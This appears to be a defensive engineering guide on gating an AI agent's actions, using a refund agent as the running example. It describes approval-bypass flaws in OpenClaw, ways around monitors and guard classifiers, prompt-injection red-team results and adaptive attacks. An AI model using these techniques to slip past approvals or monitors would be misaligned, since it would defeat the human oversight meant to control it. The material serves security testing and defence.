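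Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, defines two modes for a tool's server to ask the user questions. In form mode, the harness displays a form and passes the answers back, so they travel in-band. In URL mode, the user opens a web page, and the harness receives only its address. The harness must show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it in a way that prevents the model from reading the page or what the user types.

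The specification requires URL mode for passwords, payment credentials and other secrets, but not for approvals, so a server can use an ordinary form to ask whether to delete data. Vercel lists confirming such a deletion as one reason for a server to ask the user a question. Forms can also include default answers, which harnesses are supposed to fill in for the user. A form can be good enough for approving a harmless choice, but a harness that lets the model fill it in would let the agent approve its own action. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to the programs people use them in, has adopted the same two modes.

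In URL mode, the harness returns "accept" when the user agrees to open the page. Developers can easily mistake this for approval of the action itself. A server that made a payment on "accept" would do so before the user had approved it, so the server has to check its own record of what happened on the page. An earlier version had a separate message to announce that the user had finished, but Model Context Protocol (2026) lists its removal in July. The harness now repeats the original request, and the server either completes it or asks again.

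The specification also describes an attack in which Alice starts a request and tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account, but the server attaches his access to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request. The refund agent shouldn't use this rule, because the customer starts the request and must not approve it. Its approval page should instead check for a manager's login and name the customer and the order, so that the manager knows which refund they are approving.

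| | EU payment rules | CIBA | URL mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The payer | The person named in the request | The user who started the request |
| What the approval is tied to | The amount and the payee | The request number | Whatever the server records |
| Protection against reuse | The code works once | The request number works once | Left to the server |
| What the refund agent must add | The order and the manager's identity | The order, amount and card | A manager's login and every field in the signed approval |

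Harnesses don't have to support both modes, and a server must not use a mode that the harness lacks. If a tool needs approval through a web page and the harness supports only forms, the tool should refuse the action rather than accept approval through a form.

### When the screen shows something else

A signature can't help if the manager approves one thing on the screen and the software signs another. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), a July advisory, describes this fault in OpenClaw's approvals for shell commands. If a command was very long, the screen showed a shortened version, but OpenClaw would run the full one once it was approved. An approver could therefore see a harmless beginning and approve whatever followed it. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.18. Corgea's *OpenClaw* adds that the attacker needed an account that could request commands, and advises people on older versions not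 to approve unusually long commands.

OpenClaw's developers had already fixed a related mismatch in March. For some commands, the screen showed only the inner part, but OpenClaw also ran the program wrapped around it. According to CVELogic's *OpenClaw* (2026), the developers tied approvals to the exact arguments that would run and kept the readable text as a preview. But the shortened display remained until May. A reviewer therefore has to test both that the approval is tied to the right command and that the screen shows the whole command.

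The approval screen should therefore build its text from the same fields that the staff system signs. If an action is too long to show in full, the screen can make the approver scroll to the end before the button works, or the gate can refuse to create the request. The refund agent mostly avoids this problem because an order number, an amount and a card fit on a few lines. A coding agent can't always avoid it, because a command can run to several thousand characters and nobody will read all of that carefully. Refusing such commands is the safer default, and the agent can usually split the work into shorter commands.

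### When the target changes after approval

An approver can also see the whole command and still not know what will run. GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) describes a case where the approved command ran a script. A caller could rewrite the script after the approval, and OpenClaw would run the new contents because the command had not changed. The first repair, on 7 March, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. The next day, a maintainer found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, and a second repair followed on 9 March. OpenClaw now takes a snapshot of the script at approval and refuses to run it if the file has changed.

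The folder where a command runs can also change after approval. VulnCheck's *Approval Bypass via Parent Symlink Current Working Directory Rebind* describes an attacker who redirected part of the folder's path, so the unchanged command ran in a different place. Security engineers call both faults a gap between the time of check and the time of use.

One general fix is to sign a fingerprint of everything the action depends on. The approval includes H(f), where f is the script's content at approval and H is a function that gives practically every different content a different fingerprint. Before running the script, the gate computes the fingerprint again and refuses if the two differ. If they match, the gate should run the copy it just checked, because the original file could change between the check and the run.

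For the camera refund, the danger is that an approval field may refer to a value that can change. If the approval listed only "the card on file", a customer could change that card while the manager was deciding, so the approval should hold the identifier of the actual card. The gate should also repeat its other checks when it pays, in case the warehouse has since corrected the return record or somebody has placed a hold on the ticket.

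### Standing approvals and crowded queues

Managers will still want to answer some questions only once. OpenClaw offers an "allow always" choice for commands, and OSV's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution* (2026) explains how it could allow too much. Some small programs only start another program, for instance with a time limit. When a user permanently approved such a command, OpenClaw remembered the outer program and later let it start a different one without asking. Version 2026.2.22 fixed this by making OpenClaw remember the inner program and ask again if it can't identify one. OSV's *Arbitrary Execution Allowlist via Wrapper Carrier Executables* (2026) records a variant of the fault that lasted until version 2026.3.28.

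The two repairs suggest that software is bad at guessing which future actions a person meant to include. It is safer to treat a standing approval as a change to the gate's policy, with the limits written out for the person who makes it. The European payment rules do this in several ways:

- A payer can list trusted payees and skip the full check when paying them, but creating or changing the list requires a full check.
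- A payer can approve a recurring payment once if every payment has the same amount and the same payee.
- Remote payments of up to €30 can go through without a full check until they pass either €100 in total or five in a row since the last one.
- A payer can approve a batch of payments with one code, which is tied to the total and to the named payees.

The refund company's rule of $200 per customer in 30 days resembles the third of these. The fourth would help a manager with forty routine refunds to review, as long as the screen lists each one and the approval covers exactly that list. Changing one amount would then void the approval for the whole batch.

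Managers may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run single actions. These users don't approve everything, so managers may well read a handful of large refund requests a day. The comparison doesn't measure how well people catch harmful actions, though, because they may reject a plan they dislike without having spotted any danger.

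An attacker can also flood the manager's queue with requests. CIBA lets a provider require a user code, a secret that the approver gives the service before it can send requests to their phone. This keeps strangers from sending requests to anyone whose phone number they know. A customer of the refund agent can't supply a manager's code, so the gate should instead check the order, the price and the warehouse's record before it creates a request, and allow only one open request per order. Filling the queue would then require returning a large number of expensive goods.

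If the manager declines a refund, the gate should record the refusal and keep the refund declined until staff reopen it. Otherwise the agent could keep submitting the same refund until somebody approved it by accident. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes declining a request from closing the window without answering, and suggests asking again later if the person only closed the window. The gate should not release money if the manager closes the window or the request expires.

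### When to ask and when to refuse

Asking a person with authority makes sense when the action could be acceptable and that person has information the gate lacks. If no answer would make the action acceptable, asking only creates a chance of a wrong "yes". In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard model to choose between executing an action, asking the user, and refusing. It should ask when an action is permissible but its purpose or target is unclear, and refuse when the action is unacceptable whatever the user intends.

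The model gives each verdict a probability: p_E for executing, p_A for asking and p_R for refusing. If p_R is at least as large as both of the others, the guard refuses. Otherwise it computes:

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

The guard executes the action if q reaches a threshold that the developer chooses, and otherwise asks the user. For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, q is 0.625, so the action would run at a threshold of 0.5 but go to the user at 0.7. The threshold doesn't affect refusals, so a company that wants fewer interruptions can lower it without allowing anything the guard refuses.

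Models without this training often got the distinction wrong. On 1,436 test actions, the strongest commercial models agreed with the expected verdict about 70% to 73% of the time. Small open-weight models rarely asked, and ran more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly in only 3.7% of cases but ran more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about. Chen and colleagues report that their guard kept both error rates low. Two language models wrote the expected verdicts. The researchers checked all of those in the test set, but other people might judge some actions differently.

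Changing the threshold can't override the guard's refusal, but text in the task, the history or the stored notes about the user could still lower p_R, because the guard reads all three. Chen and colleagues partly anticipated this by training the guard on stored notes that tell the agent to cross a safety boundary. A gate can enforce the most important refusals more reliably because it doesn't take this text as input.

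Claude Code's auto mode has refusals of this kind, called hard denials. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. A user can leave auto mode in seconds with a keystroke or a menu choice, but a sentence in a file can't switch it off. Administrators can add their own rules, which hold even when a user in the organisation asks for an exception. The classifier could still miss a disguised command that sends secrets outside.

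An action deserves a hard denial if the agent seldom needs it, the damage would be hard to reverse, and staff have another way to do it. For the refund agent, the gate might sort requests like this:

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $150 for returned headphones | Allow | The refund meets every condition |
| $900 for the returned camera | Ask a manager | Only the limit stands in the way |
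| $1,900 for a laptop with no recorded return | Refuse | The warehouse has to correct its record first if it made a mistake |
| $900 for the camera, paid to a different card | Refuse | The agent never needs to choose the card |
| A higher limit for the agent itself | Refuse | Only an administrator may change the policy |

A customer whose original card has closed has an honest reason to want the money sent elsewhere. The gate still blocks the payment, so the agent passes the case to a staff member, who confirms the customer's identity, logs in to the provider's website with their own account, and sends the money.

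## Testing that no text can change the verdict

On paper, nothing a customer writes can now raise a refund above the limit. The running system may still differ from the design, perhaps because an old payment key still works or a folder has the wrong permissions. A reviewer can look for such differences with four tests, in this order:

1. Coverage: check that every route to a payment goes through the gate.
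2. Invariance: submit the same refund with different conversations around it, and check that the verdict stays the same.
3. Write access: try to change the policy, settings, approvals and logs from the agent's own account.
4. Failure: stop or delay each check, and confirm that the gate refuses the payment.

The coverage test comes first because the other three tests reveal nothing about a payment that never reaches the gate. None of the four needs a language model, because the reviewer sends tool calls directly, as though an attacker controlled everything the model proposes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) makes the same assumption about the strongest attacker in its study of agent defences.

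The reviewer should test a copy of the system connected to the payment provider's test account. Each session should start with one refund request that the gate must allow and one that it must refuse. Without the first request, a crashed gate would pass most of the tests because it issues no refunds.

### Coverage

A control can check only the actions that pass through it, and an agent usually has several ways to act. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect, including tool calls, direct network connections, background processes and scheduled jobs. Their software, also called guardscope, measures which of these routes a control actually checks.

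Guardscope first analyses the control's source code and predicts, for each route, whether the control can check it. It then runs 15 fixed actions through a real harness, replaying them from a script so that every run is the same. During each run, a sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles files, processes and network connections, keeps an independent record. If an action took effect but the control recorded no decision, guardscope counts the control as bypassed. If the control recorded a denial, guardscope checks the kernel's record for traces of the action, so it also catches denials that didn't stop the action.

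Toyoda and colleagues ran two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw. They tested two gateways that sit between a harness and its tools: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway. They also tested ActPlane, a control that works inside the kernel, and Pi's built-in checks.

| Position of the control | Routes it should always check, out of 15 | What the runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Between the harness and its networked tools | 1 | It checked calls to those tools and nothing else |
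| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | The block also stopped two direct connections |
| The same, with local tools routed through it too | 3 | It also checked calls to local tools |
| Inside the harness | 5 | It checked calls to both kinds of tool |
| In the kernel | 13 | It checked 7 of the 15 actions, none of them tool calls |

One setup, which combined a gateway with Pi's own permission checks, covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including file writes, new processes, direct network connections and access to credentials, took effect without any policy decision. ActPlane checked none of the tool calls and seven of the other eight actions, missing one network message because of a documented gap.

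The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the predictions have not been measured, and OpenClaw ran in only one of the positions. The researchers drew up the list of routes with help from two AI models and have not proved that it is complete. A "checked" action is only one that reached a control, and the control may still have made a bad decision.

The refund agent's gate is better placed than most of these controls, as long as nothing else the agent can reach holds a payment key. To check this, the reviewer should list every key, login and program that can move money, then try to get a refund through each route, including a direct connection, a resumed session and another agent. The list should also include anything that can issue gift cards, discount codes or replacement orders, since a dishonest customer could profit from those too.

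The payment provider's ledger can do the job of the kernel sensor, because the agent can't write to it. Every refund in the ledger should match a gate verdict or, if staff paid it by hand, a staff login. Suppose the ledger shows 41 refunds and the gate's log shows 40, with no refunds by staff. The extra one comes from a nightly job that retries failed refunds using the old payment key, which the developers never cancelled when they gave the gate a new one. They need to cancel the old key, send the retries through the gate and run the test again.

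### Invariance

For the second test, the reviewer keeps the proposed refund the same and changes only the conversation. A payment from an earlier run would change the customer's total, so the reviewer restores the database and the clock before each run. The table shows two gates' results for the $900 camera refund. The first gate is the faulty design, whose code searches the conversation for the demonstration phrase before applying the limit.

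| Conversation around the request | Gate that searches for the phrase | Rebuilt gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuse |
| An ordinary ticket | Refuse | Refuse |
| A ticket claiming that a manager agreed | Refuse | Refuse |
| A ticket containing the phrase | Allow | Refuse |
| An ordinary ticket, with the phrase in the order notes | Allow | Refuse |

Each "allow" in the middle column shows that text in the conversation can override the check. The reviewer should repeat the test with amounts just above and below the limit, and with kinds of text that have worked elsewhere, such as invisible characters, spelled-out control markers and forged message histories.

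No reviewer can try every conversation. Someone who didn't know the demonstration phrase, for example, would try only the first three conversations, see three refusals and approve the gate. Recording exactly what the gate receives is more informative. If its inputs are identical in every run and it reads nothing else, the result also covers conversations that nobody tried. To make sure it reads nothing else, the developers can run the gate under an account that has no access to the stored conversations or to any model.

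The guard model complicates this test because a suspicious ticket is supposed to lead to a hold. The reviewer can run the test twice, first with the holds fixed and then with the guard running. In the first run, no verdict should change. In the second, a verdict may change from "allow" to "refuse" but never the other way.

The same action can also be written in different ways. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four monitors of increasing strictness and counted how many of 33 variants of harmful calls each would let through. The variants included an extra recipient hidden in a list and a number written as text.

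| Monitor | Harmful variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| More careful checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task | 1 |

When nobody varied the spelling, the simple and the careful checks let through similar shares of attacks, 21% and 22%, with a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, acting as the agent. A test set without spelling variants would have hidden the difference between 18 and 6. For the refund gate, the reviewer should write the amount as text, with extra decimals, with a minus sign and in another currency. The gate should either give the same verdict as for the usual spelling of the same amount or refuse the request.

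### Write access

The reviewer now works from the agent's own account, with its tools and network access, and tries to change everything the gate relies on. For the refund agent, that means the policy, the settings, the approvals, the list of used approval numbers, the holds, the order and return records, and the log. An agent that can't edit a policy file may still be able to delete it or replace the folder it is in, so the reviewer tries those too.

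An error message is weak evidence that a change failed. The reviewer should use an administrator's account to take a fingerprint of each item before and after the test, then compare the two.

A reviewer who only tries to write to files and tables directly will miss tools that run under another account. Suppose the agent can't access the return records but has a tool for adding notes to orders. The tool runs under the warehouse system's account and accepts any field name. The reviewer uses it to mark a $150 pair of headphones as returned, requests a refund, and the gate pays. The test has failed even though every permission on the agent's own account was correct. The developers should restrict the tool to the notes field.

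Testers need to try deleting log entries as well as editing them. Chained fingerprints reveal an edit to an old entry, but deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The company can detect such a deletion by regularly copying the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a system the agent can't reach.

### Failure

For the last test, the reviewer breaks each service that the gate depends on, one at a time. The service should stop completely in one run, answer too late in another, and return something unreadable in a third. In every case, the provider's ledger should show no payment. The reviewer then restores the service and makes sure that the refused refund doesn't go through without a fresh check. Part of the record for a valid $150 refund might look like this:

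| What the reviewer broke | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Return records unavailable | Refuse | Refused |
| Order database answers after the time limit | Refuse | Refused |
| Log storage full | Refuse | Refused |
| Guard model stopped | Refuse | Paid $150 |

The rebuilt gate fails the last of these. Its sixth condition is that no guard model or member of staff has placed a hold on the ticket. When the guard model is down, there is no hold, so the condition is met just as if the guard had checked the ticket and found nothing wrong. The developers should make the condition require a record that the guard finished checking this ticket and placed no hold. A customer might deceive the guard into writing that record, but the other five conditions would still apply.

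The reviewer should also stop the gate itself just after it sends a payment. When the gate restarts, it should find the payment in the provider's records and not send it again.

### A sample of attacks and its limits

These tests can show that a gate ignores the conversation. For the models around it, a reviewer can only estimate how often they fail.

Anthropic commissioned such an estimate for Claude Code from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tests used the versions available on 17 July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. Trajectory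 Labs used its own browser tools, so the tests did not include any safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions.

The zero is also weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. With Claude Code's checks bypassed, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test showed more about Auto-review, which cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. A reviewer should always run the attacks on an unprotected version first, because attacks that fail without a defence can't show whether the defence works.

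Zero successes in a sample doesn't mean a success rate of zero. Let p be the true rate. If the n attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 independent attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. But these attempts are ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If the ten runs of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the sample contains only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4%.

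The true limit lies in between, depending on how much repeated runs vary. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, the best attack on the careful argument checks had an estimated success rate of 23% after both one attempt and ten, because the same tasks failed every time. With only a warning in the prompt as a defence, the rate rose from 77% to 85%, whereas fully independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%. The 4% figure is therefore the cautious one to use. Adding scenarios would lower that figure faster than adding repeats, and about 600 scenarios without a success would bring it down to 0.5%.

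Even the 4% applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Willison notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that Rehberger's August attack on auto mode, for example, did not fit the usual definition of a prompt injection.

Testing can also improve a guard. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot whose methods included inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks withheld from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the classifier now caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

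The test behind the 7% figure included attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the repairs, so new attacks may well succeed more often. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it tested, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It also warns that the attacks were deliberately malicious, so the figure is not the miss rate in ordinary use. The newly missed attacks are a reason to keep every old test case, because an improved overall score can hide them.

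Managers who approve refunds also make mistakes, and the company can measure how often by occasionally adding a fake request that they should decline and that can't lead to a payment. By the same formula, a manager who catches all of 30 fake requests might still miss almost 10% of them in the long run.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Every tested model therefore faced a fixed set of attacks not tailored to it. A real attacker can revise an attack after seeing how the model responds.

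*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of them. Automated attackers that revised their attempts after each result broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For one model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human attackers succeeded in every case.

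Fixed test sets mislead because they are small and public, and developers often use the same examples to build the defence. A good score may then show only that the defence works against those examples. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At most, an experiment can show that testers tried hard to break the defence and failed.

Both models and attackers have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that fixed attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025 and that human attackers now rarely succeed against some of them. They tested seven models on 100 scenarios, using automated attackers of different strengths. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood three weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios when each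 had 150 tries. It withstood the strongest attacker in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when that attacker had up to 320 tries. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and the injected instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model may be more willing to perform. The figures therefore measure how often the model obeys injected text more than how likely it is to cause harm. The model's score ranged from 100% to 66% depending on the attacker and the number of tries, so a score means little without those details.

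There is less evidence about defences in ordinary code, but it is more encouraging. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to get around Progent did no better, at 2.6%. It targeted the only part of Progent that uses a model, a step that can loosen the rules after reading tool results. The test used a single attack template on a small model, and the researchers suspect that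 disguising the attack also made the agent less likely to obey it. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and nobody has peer-reviewed the result.

A weak attacker can make any defence look strong. *RAISED* (2026) tested defended models with an automated attacker, which made no progress against most of them. The paper leaves those runs out of its results because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

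For the refund agent, the company should give testers the prompts, the policy and the gate's code, let them see each verdict, and pay them for successes. It should use the provider's test ledger to determine what counts as a success, since a model acting as judge can also be fooled. Any refund that breaks the policy reveals a fault in the gate, however many attempts it took. If testers get a suspicious refund past the guard without breaking the policy, the company should record how many times they succeeded, how many attempts they made and how many different scenarios they tried.

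### Signs to watch for in the logs

Some faults will appear only in live use. To make them traceable, the gate should log its inputs, the policy version, the verdict and the reason for every request. Staff can then run old requests through the gate again with the same inputs and policy, and any different verdict needs an explanation. These signs also deserve an alarm:

- The provider's ledger contains a refund with no matching gate verdict or staff login.
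- The gate refuses a refund and later allows it, although no approval, record or policy has changed in between.
- Refunds cluster just below $200, especially on new accounts.
- The guard gives no verdict more often than usual, or hasn't placed a hold for weeks.
- A manager approves large refunds within seconds, or outside working hours.
- The agent's account tries to open a policy file or connect directly to the payment provider.
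- The policy changes without a named administrator, or the gate switches to log-only mode.

Most of these have innocent explanations. For example, a shop that sells many $190 coats will see refunds cluster below $200. But the first two mean that the gate has failed or the records are incomplete. Each day, the company can also send the live gate a refund request that it must refuse, using a dummy order that can't lead to a real payment. The company should raise an alarm if the refusal doesn't appear in the log.

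### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies to the version that the reviewer tested. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a new version of a monitor comes out or when the models it watches become riskier. For the refund agent, the team can link each kind of change to the tests it affects:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, agent, retry job or payment key | Coverage |
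| New gate code, policy or argument format | Invariance |
| New permissions, plugins or database accounts | Write access |
| A new time limit, service or guard model | Failure |
| A new version of the agent's model or the guard, or new instructions for either | Adaptive attacks |
| A much stronger model that attackers can use | Adaptive attacks |

A new model shouldn't affect the gate, but developers often change the harness at the same time, so they should repeat the first four tests as well. These tests don't need a model and can run automatically before every release. Adaptive attacks take more resources, so a team may only be able to run them a few times a year.

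With a hosted model, the provider may change something without telling the company. Running a small set of old attacks every day can reveal this. A fixed set is good enough, because the team is only looking for changes in the results.
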